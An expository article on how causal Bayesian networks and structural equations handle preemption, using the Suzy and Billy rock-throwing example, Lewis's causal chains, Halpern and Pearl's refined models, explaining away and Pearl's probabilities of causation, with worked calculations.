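# Preemption and timing in causal Bayesian networks

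## What a causal Bayesian network says, and what preemption is

A causal Bayesian network represents how a set of variables influence one another. It consists of a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such networks to work out what they should expect to observe and what would happen if somebody intervened. Preemption is a problem about particular events. It arises when two events would each have been enough to produce an effect, but only one of them produces it. In simple cases most people can tell at once which one did. Explaining the difference between the two events is much harder, and a network with all the right arrows and probabilities can leave that difference out.

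The diagrams go back to the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) names two later books as particularly influential, one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines and one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The modern debate about preemption developed separately in philosophy, starting with David Lewis's *Causation* (1973).

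### Nodes, arrows and tables

Take two children, Suzy and Billy, who sometimes throw rocks at a bottle and are likelier to do so when somebody dares them. Four variables cover the case, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: D (somebody dares them), ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Each variable is a node. Arrows run from D to ST and to BT, and from ST and BT to BS. When an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Suppose that both children have perfect aim and that the tables are these:

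| Node | Parents | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | 0.5 |
| ST | D | 0.8 after a dare, 0.2 without one |
| BT | D | 0.8 after a dare, 0.2 without one |
| BS | ST, BT | 1 if at least one child throws, 0 if neither does |

An arrow stands for a direct causal influence, where "direct" is relative to the chosen variables. If we add a node for Suzy's rock in mid-air, her throw influences the bottle only through that node. An arrow means only that changing the parent changes the child for some setting of the other variables. For example, the graph has an arrow from ST to BS because changing ST changes BS when BT is 0, even though it doesn't when BT is 1.

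To get the probability of a complete course of events, multiply the entries, one from each table:

P(D, ST, BT, BS) = P(D) × P(ST | D) × P(BT | D) × P(BS | ST, BT)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability that somebody dares the children, Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and the bottle shatters is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08. Nine numbers in the tables determine the probabilities of all sixteen combinations.

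This product rule assumes the Markov condition, under which a node, given the values of its parents, is independent of every variable that is not one of its direct or indirect effects. Once you know whether there was a dare, learning that Suzy threw gives you no further information about whether Billy threw. Likewise, once you know who threw, learning whether there was a dare gives you no further information about the bottle. Papineau (2025) observes that the literature on causal inference normally uses this condition to get from correlations to causal connections. Here the two throws are correlated because they share the parent D, although neither influences the other.

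The diagram must also contain no cycles, meaning that no route along the arrows may lead from a node back to itself. If there were a cycle, we could not work through the nodes with parents always before children. Feedback is common in the world, but Halpern and Pearl (2008) reply in *Causes and Explanations* that one can always attach times to events and so put the variables in order, which makes the ban a minor restriction.

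### Seeing and setting

A Bayesian network is causal if it has a rule for interventions as well as probabilities. An intervention sets a node to a value from outside the network. We represent it by deleting the arrows into that node from the diagram and that node's table from the product rule, leaving everything else unchanged.

Suppose you see that Suzy isn't throwing. Only Billy can break the bottle now, so the probability that it shatters is the probability that he throws. The fact that Suzy isn't throwing is evidence that nobody dared the children, and it lowers the probability of a dare from 0.5 to 0.2. Billy therefore throws with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

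Now suppose you hold Suzy's arm so that she can't throw. This cuts the arrow from D to ST, so the fact that she doesn't throw is no longer evidence about the dare, whose probability stays at 0.5. Billy throws with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The bottle shatters with probability 0.5 when you set ST to 0, compared with 0.32 when you only observe that ST is 0. Randomised trials work in the same way, because deciding who takes the drug by a coin flip cuts the arrows from education or health insurance that would normally influence who takes it.

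### Structural equations and contexts

Much of the argument about preemption takes place in a simpler setting with the chances removed. A structural equation gives a node's value as a function of its parents' values, and it replaces the probability table. For the bottle the equation is

BS = max(ST, BT)

so that BS is 1 if either throw is 1. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program, as Halpern and Pearl explain. Set ST and BT to 0 and BS becomes 0. Put a steel box over the bottle, which sets BS to 0 from outside, and nothing follows about who threw.

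The diagram contains less information than the equations. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed. The two versions have the same diagram and differ only in the equation for the fire.

The context is the setting of the background variables, which the equations don't determine, in one actual case. Once the context is fixed, a model without cycles gives every variable exactly one value. The context can include the dare, along with the children's moods and the wind. That leaves three nodes, ST, BT and BS, and this coarse network causes the trouble later. The dare must be fixed, however. If it still varied from day to day and we only deleted its node, the probability that both children throw would be 0.34, compared with 0.25 if they threw independently, and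 no arrow would account for the difference.

Assigning probabilities to the possible contexts makes the model probabilistic again. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that when the background variables of different nodes are mutually independent, the resulting probabilities satisfy the Markov condition. One can therefore think of a network like the one above as a deterministic model whose context is uncertain.

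### Causes in general and the cause on one occasion

An arrow in a causal Bayesian network represents a claim about variables, such as that whether Billy throws influences whether the bottle shatters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about variables, such as that how much one waters a plant influences how tall it grows, from two other kinds of causal claim. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a general claim, and "The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine.

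A causal network does not by itself identify actual causes, even when it is drawn for a single occasion. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular effect on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models points out that a model can describe the possible actions of Billy and Suzy at one place and time, with no generalisation, and the arrow from BT to BS still doesn't mean that Billy broke anything, because he may not have thrown. To find the actual cause, one needs the actual values of the variables and a further criterion.

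The obvious criterion for causation is the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748 ("if the first object had not been, the second never had existed"), and courts use it too. To apply the test in a structural model, we keep the context fixed, set the suspected cause to a different value and recompute the effect. If Suzy throws and Billy doesn't, setting ST to 0 changes BS from 1 to 0, so her throw was a cause.

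A story that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall illustrates a problem with the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. If we set ST to 0, Billy's rock shatters the bottle and BS stays at 1. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock shatters it and BS again stays at 1. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the shattering, although the bottle would be intact if neither child had thrown.

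The test correctly rules out Billy's throw as a cause because the effect doesn't depend on it, but the effect doesn't depend on Suzy's throw either. The hard part is explaining why her throw is still a cause. The same problem arises in other cases. Halpern and Pearl discuss a standard example in law, in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B gets there. They write that they, and many juries, would call fire A the actual cause, even though the house would have burned down without it. Nearly everyone judges the preempting event to be a cause, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the metaphysics of causation records two dissenters, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens.

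### Early, late and symmetric cases

In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis called this family of cases redundant causation. In each case, two events occur, either would have been followed by the effect without the other, and if neither had occurred, there would have been no effect. He classified the cases by what happens to the backup.

In early preemption, something stops the backup's process before the effect occurs. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* gives a version with the same two children. Billy stands by with a rock, ready to throw if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws and shatters the bottle, so Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw depends on Suzy's, so even a three-node network is asymmetric here. It has an extra arrow from ST to BT, with the equation BT = 1 − ST.

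In late preemption, nothing stops the backup's process until the effect has happened. In the example of the two accurate throws, Billy's rock stays on course and fails only because the bottle is already broken.

In symmetric overdetermination, such as when both rocks strike the bottle at the same instant, neither event has a better claim to be the cause. Some philosophers add trumping, an alleged kind of preemption in which both processes run to completion but a rule gives one cause priority.

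"Late" describes when the backup fails. The actual cause made the effect happen sooner in the case of Suzy and Billy, but it need not. The encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation describes a patient, Quentin, whose chemotherapy weakens his immune system, so that he catches flu and dies of pneumonia in February. Without the treatment, his cancer would have killed him in January. The treatment postponed his death, but this is still late preemption because the cancer stayed deadly until he died. One can also adjust the dates so that he would have died at the same time either way. Choosing whichever cause made the effect happen sooner therefore doesn't work as a general rule for finding the actual cause.

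### Lewis's chain, and where it breaks

In 1973 Lewis kept the but-for test, but used it to define causal dependence, a narrower relation than causation. One actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which depends on the one before. One event is a cause of another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. The last event in a chain need not depend on the first, which is how Lewis hoped to deal with backups.

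Lewis's appeal to chains of dependence works for early preemption. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. When her rock is halfway to the bottle, its presence there depends on her throw. The shattering depends on the rock's presence, because it is now too late for Billy to step in, and the bottle would have survived if the rock had vanished in mid-air. These two links connect Suzy's throw to the shattering, and no such links lead from Billy. The argument requires that, when we imagine the rock gone, we not reason backwards that Suzy can't have thrown it and that Billy would therefore have thrown his. Lewis rules out such backtracking by keeping events as they were until just before the change, which is much like cutting the arrows into a node.

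Now suppose both children throw. If Suzy's rock were removed at any point in its flight, even a centimetre from the glass, Billy's rock would still shatter the glass. The shattering therefore depends on no event in the flight of her rock, so the chain of dependence that starts with her throw does not reach the shattering.

According to Lewis's postscripts, the middle event must come after the backup has lost its chance, but early enough to belong only to the actual cause's process. Early preemption leaves time for such an event, but late preemption doesn't, because the backup loses its chance only when the effect occurs. Lewis was happy to let theory decide some exotic cases of late preemption, involving action across a gap in time or infinitely many backups. But he conceded that the kind in which a slower process simply arrives too late was "quite commonplace and not at all far-fetched".

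Lewis had earlier ignored the problem because there seemed to be a ready-made answer, which he later came to think was a bad one. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so that shattering would have been a different event, and the actual one did depend on Suzy's throw. This answer treats events as fragile, meaning that they could not have happened at another time or in another manner. Lewis's counterexamples are hard to answer. On this view, if a firing squad's victim dies a very slightly different death with eight bullets than with nine, then the soldier who refused to fire caused the death that occurred. If a big dinner slows a poison down, the dinner is a cause of the death. And if Billy's rock, close behind Suzy's, stirs the air and shifts where the splinters land, a shattering fragile enough to depend on Suzy's throw may also depend on Billy's.

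In 1986, Lewis cautiously favored quasi-dependence as the repair. If Suzy's throw and her rock's flight and impact had happened exactly as they did, under the same laws but without Billy, the shattering would have depended on the throw. Lewis proposed that the same course of events should also count as causal in the original case, since it is intrinsically the same and only the second rock removes the dependence. This correctly makes Suzy's throw a cause, but it relies on a description of what happened between the throw and the shattering, and the coarse network has no nodes for those events.

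## Two networks with the same predictions and different causes

Lewis's repair depends on what happened between the throw and the shattering, so the obvious thing to try is to add those events to the network. Halpern and Pearl do this with two new nodes. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while the glass is still intact. Assume again that both children have perfect aim and that the context settles everything else. For the case in which Suzy's rock gets there first, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give these equations:

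- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

In the refined network, Suzy's rock hits (SH) if she throws (ST). Billy's rock hits (BH) if he throws (BT) and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters (BS) if either rock hits. When both children throw, SH is 1 and BH is 0. The coarse network lacks this asymmetry because it includes only ST, BT and BS.

### Taking the hits out again

Now remove the two new nodes by substituting their equations into the equation for the bottle:

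BS = max(ST, min(BT, 1 − ST))

If Suzy throws, the first term is 1, so BS is 1 whatever Billy does. If she doesn't, the first term is 0 and the second is min(BT, 1), which equals BT. The bottle therefore shatters if and only if at least one child throws, as in the coarse equation BS = max(ST, BT).

The match also holds under interventions. Setting ST or BT replaces the equation for that throw and leaves the equations for the hits and the bottle alone, so the substitution works for whatever value we choose. Setting BS deletes the equation for the bottle in both networks and doesn't affect the throws. We can leave each of the three nodes alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, and the coarse and refined networks give the same values of ST, BT and BS in all 27 combinations. Since this is true in every context, it stays true when we assign probabilities to the contexts. The but-for test can't distinguish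 the networks either, because it only changes a throw and recomputes the bottle.

Removing the hits is harmless because they influence only each other and the bottle, so the equation for the bottle can include all their effects. The dare could not be removed as harmlessly because it influenced both throws.

But other refined networks shrink to the same coarse one. If Billy's rock is faster, the roles swap, so BH = BT and SH = min(ST, 1 − BH). If the rocks arrive at the same instant, neither can stop the other, so SH = ST and BH = BT. In all three cases, substitution gives BS = max(ST, BT), so we can't tell from the coarse network which refined network it came from.

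When Halpern and Pearl apply their definition of actual cause to the coarse network, it counts both throws as causes, even though the network contains too little information to settle the question. This answer is reasonable if the rocks arrive together, but if Suzy's rock arrives first, it is wrong to count Billy's throw as a cause.

### When the rocks can miss

With perfect aim, both throws lead to a broken bottle with certainty, and one might suspect that the tie comes from this idealisation. It doesn't. Suppose that each rock has a 0.9 chance of hitting the bottle if it arrives while the glass is intact, and that any hit breaks the glass. The coarse table is then:

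| Suzy throws | Billy throws | Probability that the bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | 0.99 |

Statisticians call a table of this kind a noisy-OR, because each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect.

To remove the hits from a network with chances, we add up the probabilities of all the ways in which they could have turned out. If Suzy's rock is first, the sum over the values of SH and BH is

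P(BS | ST, BT) = Σ P(SH | ST) × P(BH | BT, SH) × P(BS | SH, BH)

When both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, the bottle shatters if Suzy hits (0.9) or if she misses and Billy hits (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), for a total probability of 0.99. If Billy's rock arrives first, the calculation is the same with the names exchanged. If the rocks arrive together, the bottle survives only if both miss, so it shatters with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

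The three refined networks give different probabilities for whose rock broke the bottle. Suppose that both children threw and the bottle shattered. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the probability that it broke the bottle is 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.909. If Billy's arrives first, the probability that Suzy's rock broke the bottle is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.091. If the rocks arrive together, the probability that both hit the bottle is 0.81 / 0.99, or about 0.818.

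| Order of arrival | Only Suzy's rock hit | Only Billy's rock hit | Both hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's first | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Billy's first | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0 |
| Together | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |

The coarse network is the same in every row. A researcher who recorded a million rounds of throws and bottles, or ran a million randomised trials of throwing, would estimate the 0.99 very precisely but learn nothing about which row was true.

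### What can sit inside an arrow

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* presents a similar structure with neurons instead of rocks. Its diagrams show neurons that fire or stay silent, with arrows for stimulating connections and lines ending in a dot for inhibiting ones. Neurons a and c fire at the same moment. Neuron c stimulates d, which stimulates e. Neuron a would stimulate b, which would stimulate e, but c also inhibits b, so b stays silent. Neuron c therefore caused e to fire, and a was a backup that would have made e fire by way of b if c had not fired.

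If we remove b and d, the only rule left is that e fires if a or c does. If we first move the inhibiting line so that it runs from a to d, a becomes the cause and c the backup, but removing b and d leaves the same rule for e. Hall's case is early preemption, since the backup fails before e fires. Collins's early case, in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, kept its asymmetry in a three-node network because one throw influenced the other. Here the two starting events are independent and the blocking happens further along, so the coarse network loses the asymmetry even though the preemption is early. It also omits d, which Lewis's chain needs because, with b already blocked, e depends on d and d depends on c.

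The same construction works for any effect E with two possible causes, A and C, whatever the table for E. We insert a node K that records which process reaches the effect: A's alone, C's alone, both or neither. E occurs unless K is "neither". This reproduces the original table if, for each combination of A and C, the probability that K is "neither" equals the table's probability that E does not occur. When both causes are present, we can divide the remaining probability among the other three values as we please. For the bottle, the table fixes the chance that neither rock breaks it at 0.01, and we can split the other 0.99 in any way.

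Without an assumption about the mechanism, the coarse network puts no limits on the probability that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, so the range of possible answers is even wider than the three orders of arrival suggest. Suppose that whenever both children throw, a bystander catches Billy's rock, and Suzy, who aims better with a rival beside her, hits with probability 0.99. The coarse table doesn't change, but whenever both children throw and the bottle shatters, Suzy's rock broke it, so the probability is 1. Swapping the children's roles makes it 0.

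Arrows are useful partly because of this freedom. An epidemiologist can draw an arrow from a drug to recovery and measure the strength of the influence without knowing the biochemistry in between. But when two such arrows point to the same effect, the omitted biochemistry may include one process blocking the other.

### The variable that has to differ

Halpern and Pearl conclude that, in cases of preemption, arguing that one event rather than another was the cause requires a model with a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. In the refined network, that variable is BH. They compare this to a trial in which two people have shot at a victim. To show that one shot killed him, a lawyer might present evidence that the bullet entered from the left, when the other person's bullet would have entered from the right. The evidence may concern time, for example if the other shot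 would have killed him a few seconds later, but it doesn't have to.

Halpern and Pearl consider giving BS three values: the bottle doesn't shatter, it shatters as a result of Suzy's rock, or it shatters as a result of Billy's. This gives the right answer, but they admit that it "borders on cheating", because whoever sets the value must already know the actual cause. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This fails because both rocks could hit, and the variable can't be both 1 and 0. In the resulting model, no setting of the other variables makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

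One can object that even SH and BH build in the answer. Halpern and Pearl point out that the shattering of the bottle, not Suzy's hit as such, prevents Billy's hit. They reply with a version that uses variables for successive times, without recording whose rock hit the bottle.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that these nodes change the verdict because they change the routes to the effect. The coarse network has two routes to the bottle, one from each throw. The refined network has a third, which runs from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's hit and then to the bottle. Many added nodes don't create a new route. For example, if lightning or a dropped match would each have started a forest fire, we could add a node for a small brush fire between the match and the forest fire, and there would still be just two routes. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding variables leaves the verdicts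 alone unless it changes the routes as it does in the bottle example. They call this an intuition, and they describe finding the full mathematical conditions as a research project that nobody had yet undertaken.

The simplest way to find out which refined network is right is to film many rounds in which both children throw and count how often each rock hits an intact bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, hers hits 90% of the time and Billy's 9%. If Billy's arrives first, the figures are reversed. If the rocks arrive together, each hits 90% of the time. Counting only Suzy's hits wouldn't be enough, because her rock hits 90% of the time both when it arrives first and when the rocks arrive together.

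We can also intervene on the steps in between, for example by catching Suzy's rock in mid-air, which sets SH to 0. In the network where her rock would have arrived first, this raises Billy's chance of hitting from 0.09 to 0.9. In the other two, his chance is 0.9 with or without the catch. After the catch, the bottle shatters with probability 0.9 in all three networks, so someone who watched only the bottle couldn't tell them apart. The same is true however we set the hits, because the networks differ only in how one hit affects the other, not in how the hits affect the bottle.

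An experiment that uses timing does better. If the rocks arrive one after the other, we can drop a steel shutter in front of the bottle between the two arrival times and have Billy throw alone. If his rock is the slower one, it hits the shutter and the bottle survives. If his is the faster one, it reaches the bottle before the shutter falls and breaks it nine times out of ten. We need to observe only the bottle this time, because the shutter blocks whichever rock is later, so the bottle's chance of breaking depends on the order we are trying to discover.

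We can't run any of these experiments on a single past event, so we have to rely on the traces it left. Suppose we know that Suzy's rock arrived first, so the odds are 10 to 1 that hers broke the bottle. We then find the shards to the left, where they land 95% of the time after a hit by Billy's rock and 5% after a hit by Suzy's. The odds on Suzy's rock drop to 10 to 19, a probability of about 0.34. Evidence about the order of arrival can therefore conflict with evidence from the scene.

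The shards also make the networks distinguishable when they have nodes for the throws, the bottle and the position of the shards, but none for the hits. When both children throw and the bottle shatters, the shards lie to the right about 87% of the time if Suzy's rock is first and about 13% of the time if Billy's is. The networks therefore have different probability tables, and data on throws, bottles and shards would be enough to choose between them.

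### Three readings of "cannot represent"

People who say that a causal Bayesian network cannot represent preemption may have quite different claims in mind.

Some may mean the graph alone, without tables or equations. They are right about that, but the limitation has little to do with preemption in particular. As with the two arsonists, the arrows don't show whether one cause is enough or the effect needs both. Even the refined graph doesn't show preemption by itself, since an arrow from SH to BH would also be correct if a hit by Suzy made a hit by Billy more likely. Neuron diagrams show more than these graphs do, but as Halpern and Pearl observe, they can only represent stimulating and inhibiting connections between things that are either on or off, whereas an equation can describe any kind of dependence.

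Others may mean the graph together with its tables, for a fixed set of variables. From the coarse table we can read off that either throw is sufficient and neither is necessary, but not which of the two sufficient causes acted. The substitution above proves that, for the variables ST, BT and BS, any rule that takes only the coarse network and the actual values as input must give the same verdict whether Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's did, or they arrived together. This limitation comes from the choice of variables. With nodes for the hits, or for the shards, the tables differ between these cases.

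The refined network is a counterexample to the strongest claim, that no causal Bayesian network could represent the case, whatever its variables. It requires no change to the formalism, since SH and BH are ordinary nodes with ordinary tables, the graph has no cycles, and interventions work as usual.

Even a suitable network may not contain everything a verdict requires. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that standard approaches using structural equations have deep problems, and that the most interesting is their failure to distinguish an object's default state from departures from it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept part of this. Hall and others have described pairs of cases with equations of the same form, in which a definition that seems right about one case seems wrong about the other. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that any definition of actual cause must use more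 than the equations, and they add information about what is normal. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, separately answered Hall's critique and presented counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory. This dispute is about how to get from a model to a verdict. However it is resolved, the coarse network leaves out the order of the rocks and the refined network restores it.

### Is the omission a fault?

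One reply is that the modeller chooses the variables, so a poor choice isn't a flaw in the formalism. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think the argument should be about which model better represents the aspects of the world that matter. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, once somebody has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check those equations. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, an educator poor driving lessons, a sociologist the pub by the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and each can build a model that supports their answer.

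Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that treating causation as subjective departs from the prevailing view in philosophy, which holds that causation is objective. The road engineer and the psychologist could agree on all the facts and still give different answers because they care about different ones. The rocks are a poor example of this subjectivity, because somebody who uses the coarse network to argue that Billy broke the bottle has left out a fact that would make nearly everyone withdraw the claim once they knew it. Halpern and Hitchcock propose testing a choice of variables by adding more and seeing whether the verdict stops changing. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent who stops adding variables at a convenient point. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached by then. For the bottle, the coarse verdict that both throws were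 causes changes as soon as the network includes the hits.

Another reply is that the coarse network loses nothing that matters for prediction or control. This is correct for every question about the throws and the bottle, as the substitution shows. Anyone who wants to keep the bottle whole has to stop both children, whichever of them throws faster. An example from Halpern and Hitchcock shows the limits of this defence. A man comes home to a stuck door, which opens only if he leans his shoulder against it and gives it a solid push. A variable recording whether he gives a solid push is enough to predict whether the door opens. But if any push sets off a sensitive burglar alarm, that variable isn't enough to predict the alarm, because it doesn't distinguish a gentle push from none.

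The coarse network also becomes inadequate when someone can intervene between the two arrivals. In the case of the two fires, Halpern and Pearl imagine firefighters who reach the house after fire A but before fire B. If they are coming, putting out fire A early saves the house, but putting out fire B does not. The equation "the house burns if either fire is lit" is correct when nobody can interfere in that interval and wrong when the firefighters are on their way. So the defence from prediction and control holds only as long as the three nodes include everything that people can observe or change and care about.

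Finally, one can treat the lack of information as a reason for a default verdict. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues for a principle of presumption, on which, roughly, we may regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. In the motivating example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Under a later definition by Halpern, whether Jane counts as having contributed depends on what else Julie could have done. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had acted differently, and both count. If she could also have given nothing, a change by Julie alone would have saved him, and Jane does not count. Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to justify, since Jane did the same thing and Bob received the same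 poison in both versions, and argues that the two main theories in the tradition of Halpern and Pearl violate the principle.

For the coarse network, the principle supports the verdict that Halpern and Pearl's definition already gives. Nothing in that network is evidence that either throw failed to contribute, so we should presume that both did. This seems a sensible rule about who has to produce evidence. If Billy's parents say his rock arrived too late, we can ask them for the film or the shards. But the rule can't replace the missing node. If Suzy's rock arrived first and both children have perfect aim, Billy's throw was not a cause, and we will wrongly presume that it was until somebody finds out the order.

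## Explaining away: which causes were present, not which one acted

Causal Bayesian networks work well for reasoning backwards from an effect, such as a broken bottle, to its possible causes. In this kind of reasoning, evidence for one cause often counts against its rival, which is easy to mistake for preemption. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. With the numbers in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, the probability that there was a burglar is 63% once you hear the alarm, and it falls to 2% if you then learn that there was an earthquake.

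This drop is called explaining away. The earthquake removes most of the reason to think that there was a burglar, but it wouldn't stop a burglar from setting off the alarm. In preemption, both causes are present and the question is which of them produced the effect.

### Working back from the broken bottle

Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw with probability 0.5, independently of each other, and that the bottle follows the noisy-OR table, in which each rock has a 0.9 chance of breaking it. Multiplying the probability of each pair of throws by the probability that the bottle then shatters gives:

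| Who throws | Probability of these throws | Probability of shattering | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| only Suzy | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| only Billy | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.2475 |

The products add to 0.6975, the probability that the bottle shatters. Suzy threw in the second and fourth rows, so the probability that she threw, given that the bottle shattered, is (0.225 + 0.2475) / 0.6975, or about 0.677. If we also learn that Billy threw, only the last two rows remain, and the probability falls to 0.2475 / (0.225 + 0.2475), or about 0.524.

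Given that the bottle shattered and Billy threw, the probability that Suzy also threw stays slightly above 0.5. Billy might have missed, so the broken bottle is still weak evidence that she threw. If Billy never missed, the probability would fall to exactly 0.5, because his throw alone would guarantee that the bottle shattered.

The calculation uses only the coarse table, so it gives 0.677 and 0.524 whatever the order of arrival. Learning that Billy threw makes it less likely that Suzy did, even if her rock always arrives first and his matters only when she misses.

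We can see the difference between evidence and blocking in the hits. Suppose both children threw, the bottle shattered, and a film shows Suzy's rock hitting it. If the rocks arrive together, the probability that Billy's rock also hit drops from 0.909 to 0.9, which is explaining away. If Suzy's arrives first, it drops from 0.091 to 0, because her hit prevents his. Suppose instead that, before anyone looks at the bottle, we guide Suzy's rock so that it is certain to hit. If the rocks arrive together, Billy's chance of hitting stays at 0.9, but if hers arrives first, it falls to 0.

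### When one cause makes the other more likely

Evidence for one cause can also raise the probability of another. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property of the table that decides which happens, and called it product synergy. Let A and B be independent causes of an effect E. Once E has occurred, the odds on A are its prior odds multiplied by how much likelier E is with A than without it. If B is present, this multiplier is P(E | A, B) / P(E | not A, B). If B is absent, it is P(E | A, not B) / P(E | not A, not B). Explaining away occurs when the first ratio is smaller than the second, which is the same as

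P(E | A, B) × P(E | not A, not B) < P(E | A, not B) × P(E | not A, B)

The prior probabilities cancel, so the result depends only on the table. For the bottle, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The inequality reverses if a damp forest burns with probability 0.1 when neither or only one of two arsonists drops a match, and 0.9 when both do. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.01. If each arsonist drops a match with probability 0.5, a fire raises the probability that the first did so to 0.833, and learning that the second did too raises it to 0.9.

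Explaining away can still occur when two causes strengthen each other. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer figures from a 1986 study. The risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure (the baseline), 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. The combined risk is far more than the sum of the separate ones, but its product with the baseline risk (4.51 × 0.12 ≈ 0.54) is less than the product of the separate risks (0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 0.64). If the two exposures are independent in the population, learning that a patient with lung cancer worked with asbestos therefore makes it slightly less likely that the patient smoked. If the baseline risk were 0.15%, the same information would make smoking slightly more likely.

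An unobserved cause can also change the direction. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives an example in which the table for A and B satisfies the inequality whether a third cause is present or absent. If the third cause is unobserved and present half the time, the averaged probabilities of the effect are 0.99 with both A and B, 0.5 with either alone and 0.3 with neither. Since 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5, evidence for A then makes B more likely.

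This can't happen with a noisy-OR. If the two causes have strengths a and b, and the effect occurs with probability l when neither is present, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by (1 − l) × a × b. An unobserved third cause of the same kind only increases l. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that explaining away holds in every noisy-OR table.

### When both throws are certain

Now suppose witnesses saw both children throw. The probability that each threw is 1, so explaining away can't change it, but we still don't know whose rock broke the bottle.

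One might try to answer with the probability of necessity, which is designed for single cases. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. It applies the but-for test to a case whose details we don't fully know. Pearl defined it using structural models in *Probabilities of causation*, and Tian and Pearl (2000) tightened his results in a follow-up with the same main title.

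Suppose both children throw in each of 1,000 rounds, and sort the rounds by what each rock would do if it reached an intact bottle. Both rocks would hit in 810 rounds, only Suzy's in 90, only Billy's in 90, and neither in 10. The bottle shatters in 990 rounds. Without Suzy's throw, it would have survived in 90 of these, the ones in which Billy's rock would have missed. The probability of necessity for her throw is therefore 90 / 990, or about 0.091, and the same count gives 0.091 for Billy's. The order of arrival doesn't affect this calculation, so the result for Suzy's throw is 0.091 even if her rock arrives first and the probability that it broke the bottle is 0.909.

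For the slower rock, the probability of necessity equals the probability that it broke the bottle, because it breaks the bottle only when the faster one misses, and those are exactly the rounds in which the slower throw was necessary. The faster rock breaks the bottle in 900 rounds, but in 810 of them the slower one would have broken it a moment later. Those 810 rounds are the cases of preemption, and they do not count toward the faster throw's probability of necessity.

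Pearl also defined a probability of sufficiency, the chance that introducing the cause would produce the effect in a case where both are absent. It doesn't help here, because it is 0.9 for each throw in all three orders.

Pearl acknowledged this limitation with an example in which either of two switches turns on a light, but switch 1 also disconnects switch 2 from the circuit. With both switches on, nobody would hesitate to call switch 1 the actual cause. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can't account for this, because they depend only on how the light responds to the switches, not on the wiring. Pearl also considered only whether an effect occurs within a given period, not when. Tian and Pearl report the conclusion that both measures are "too crude" for processes with several stages, and that a definition of causation must account for the intermediate steps.

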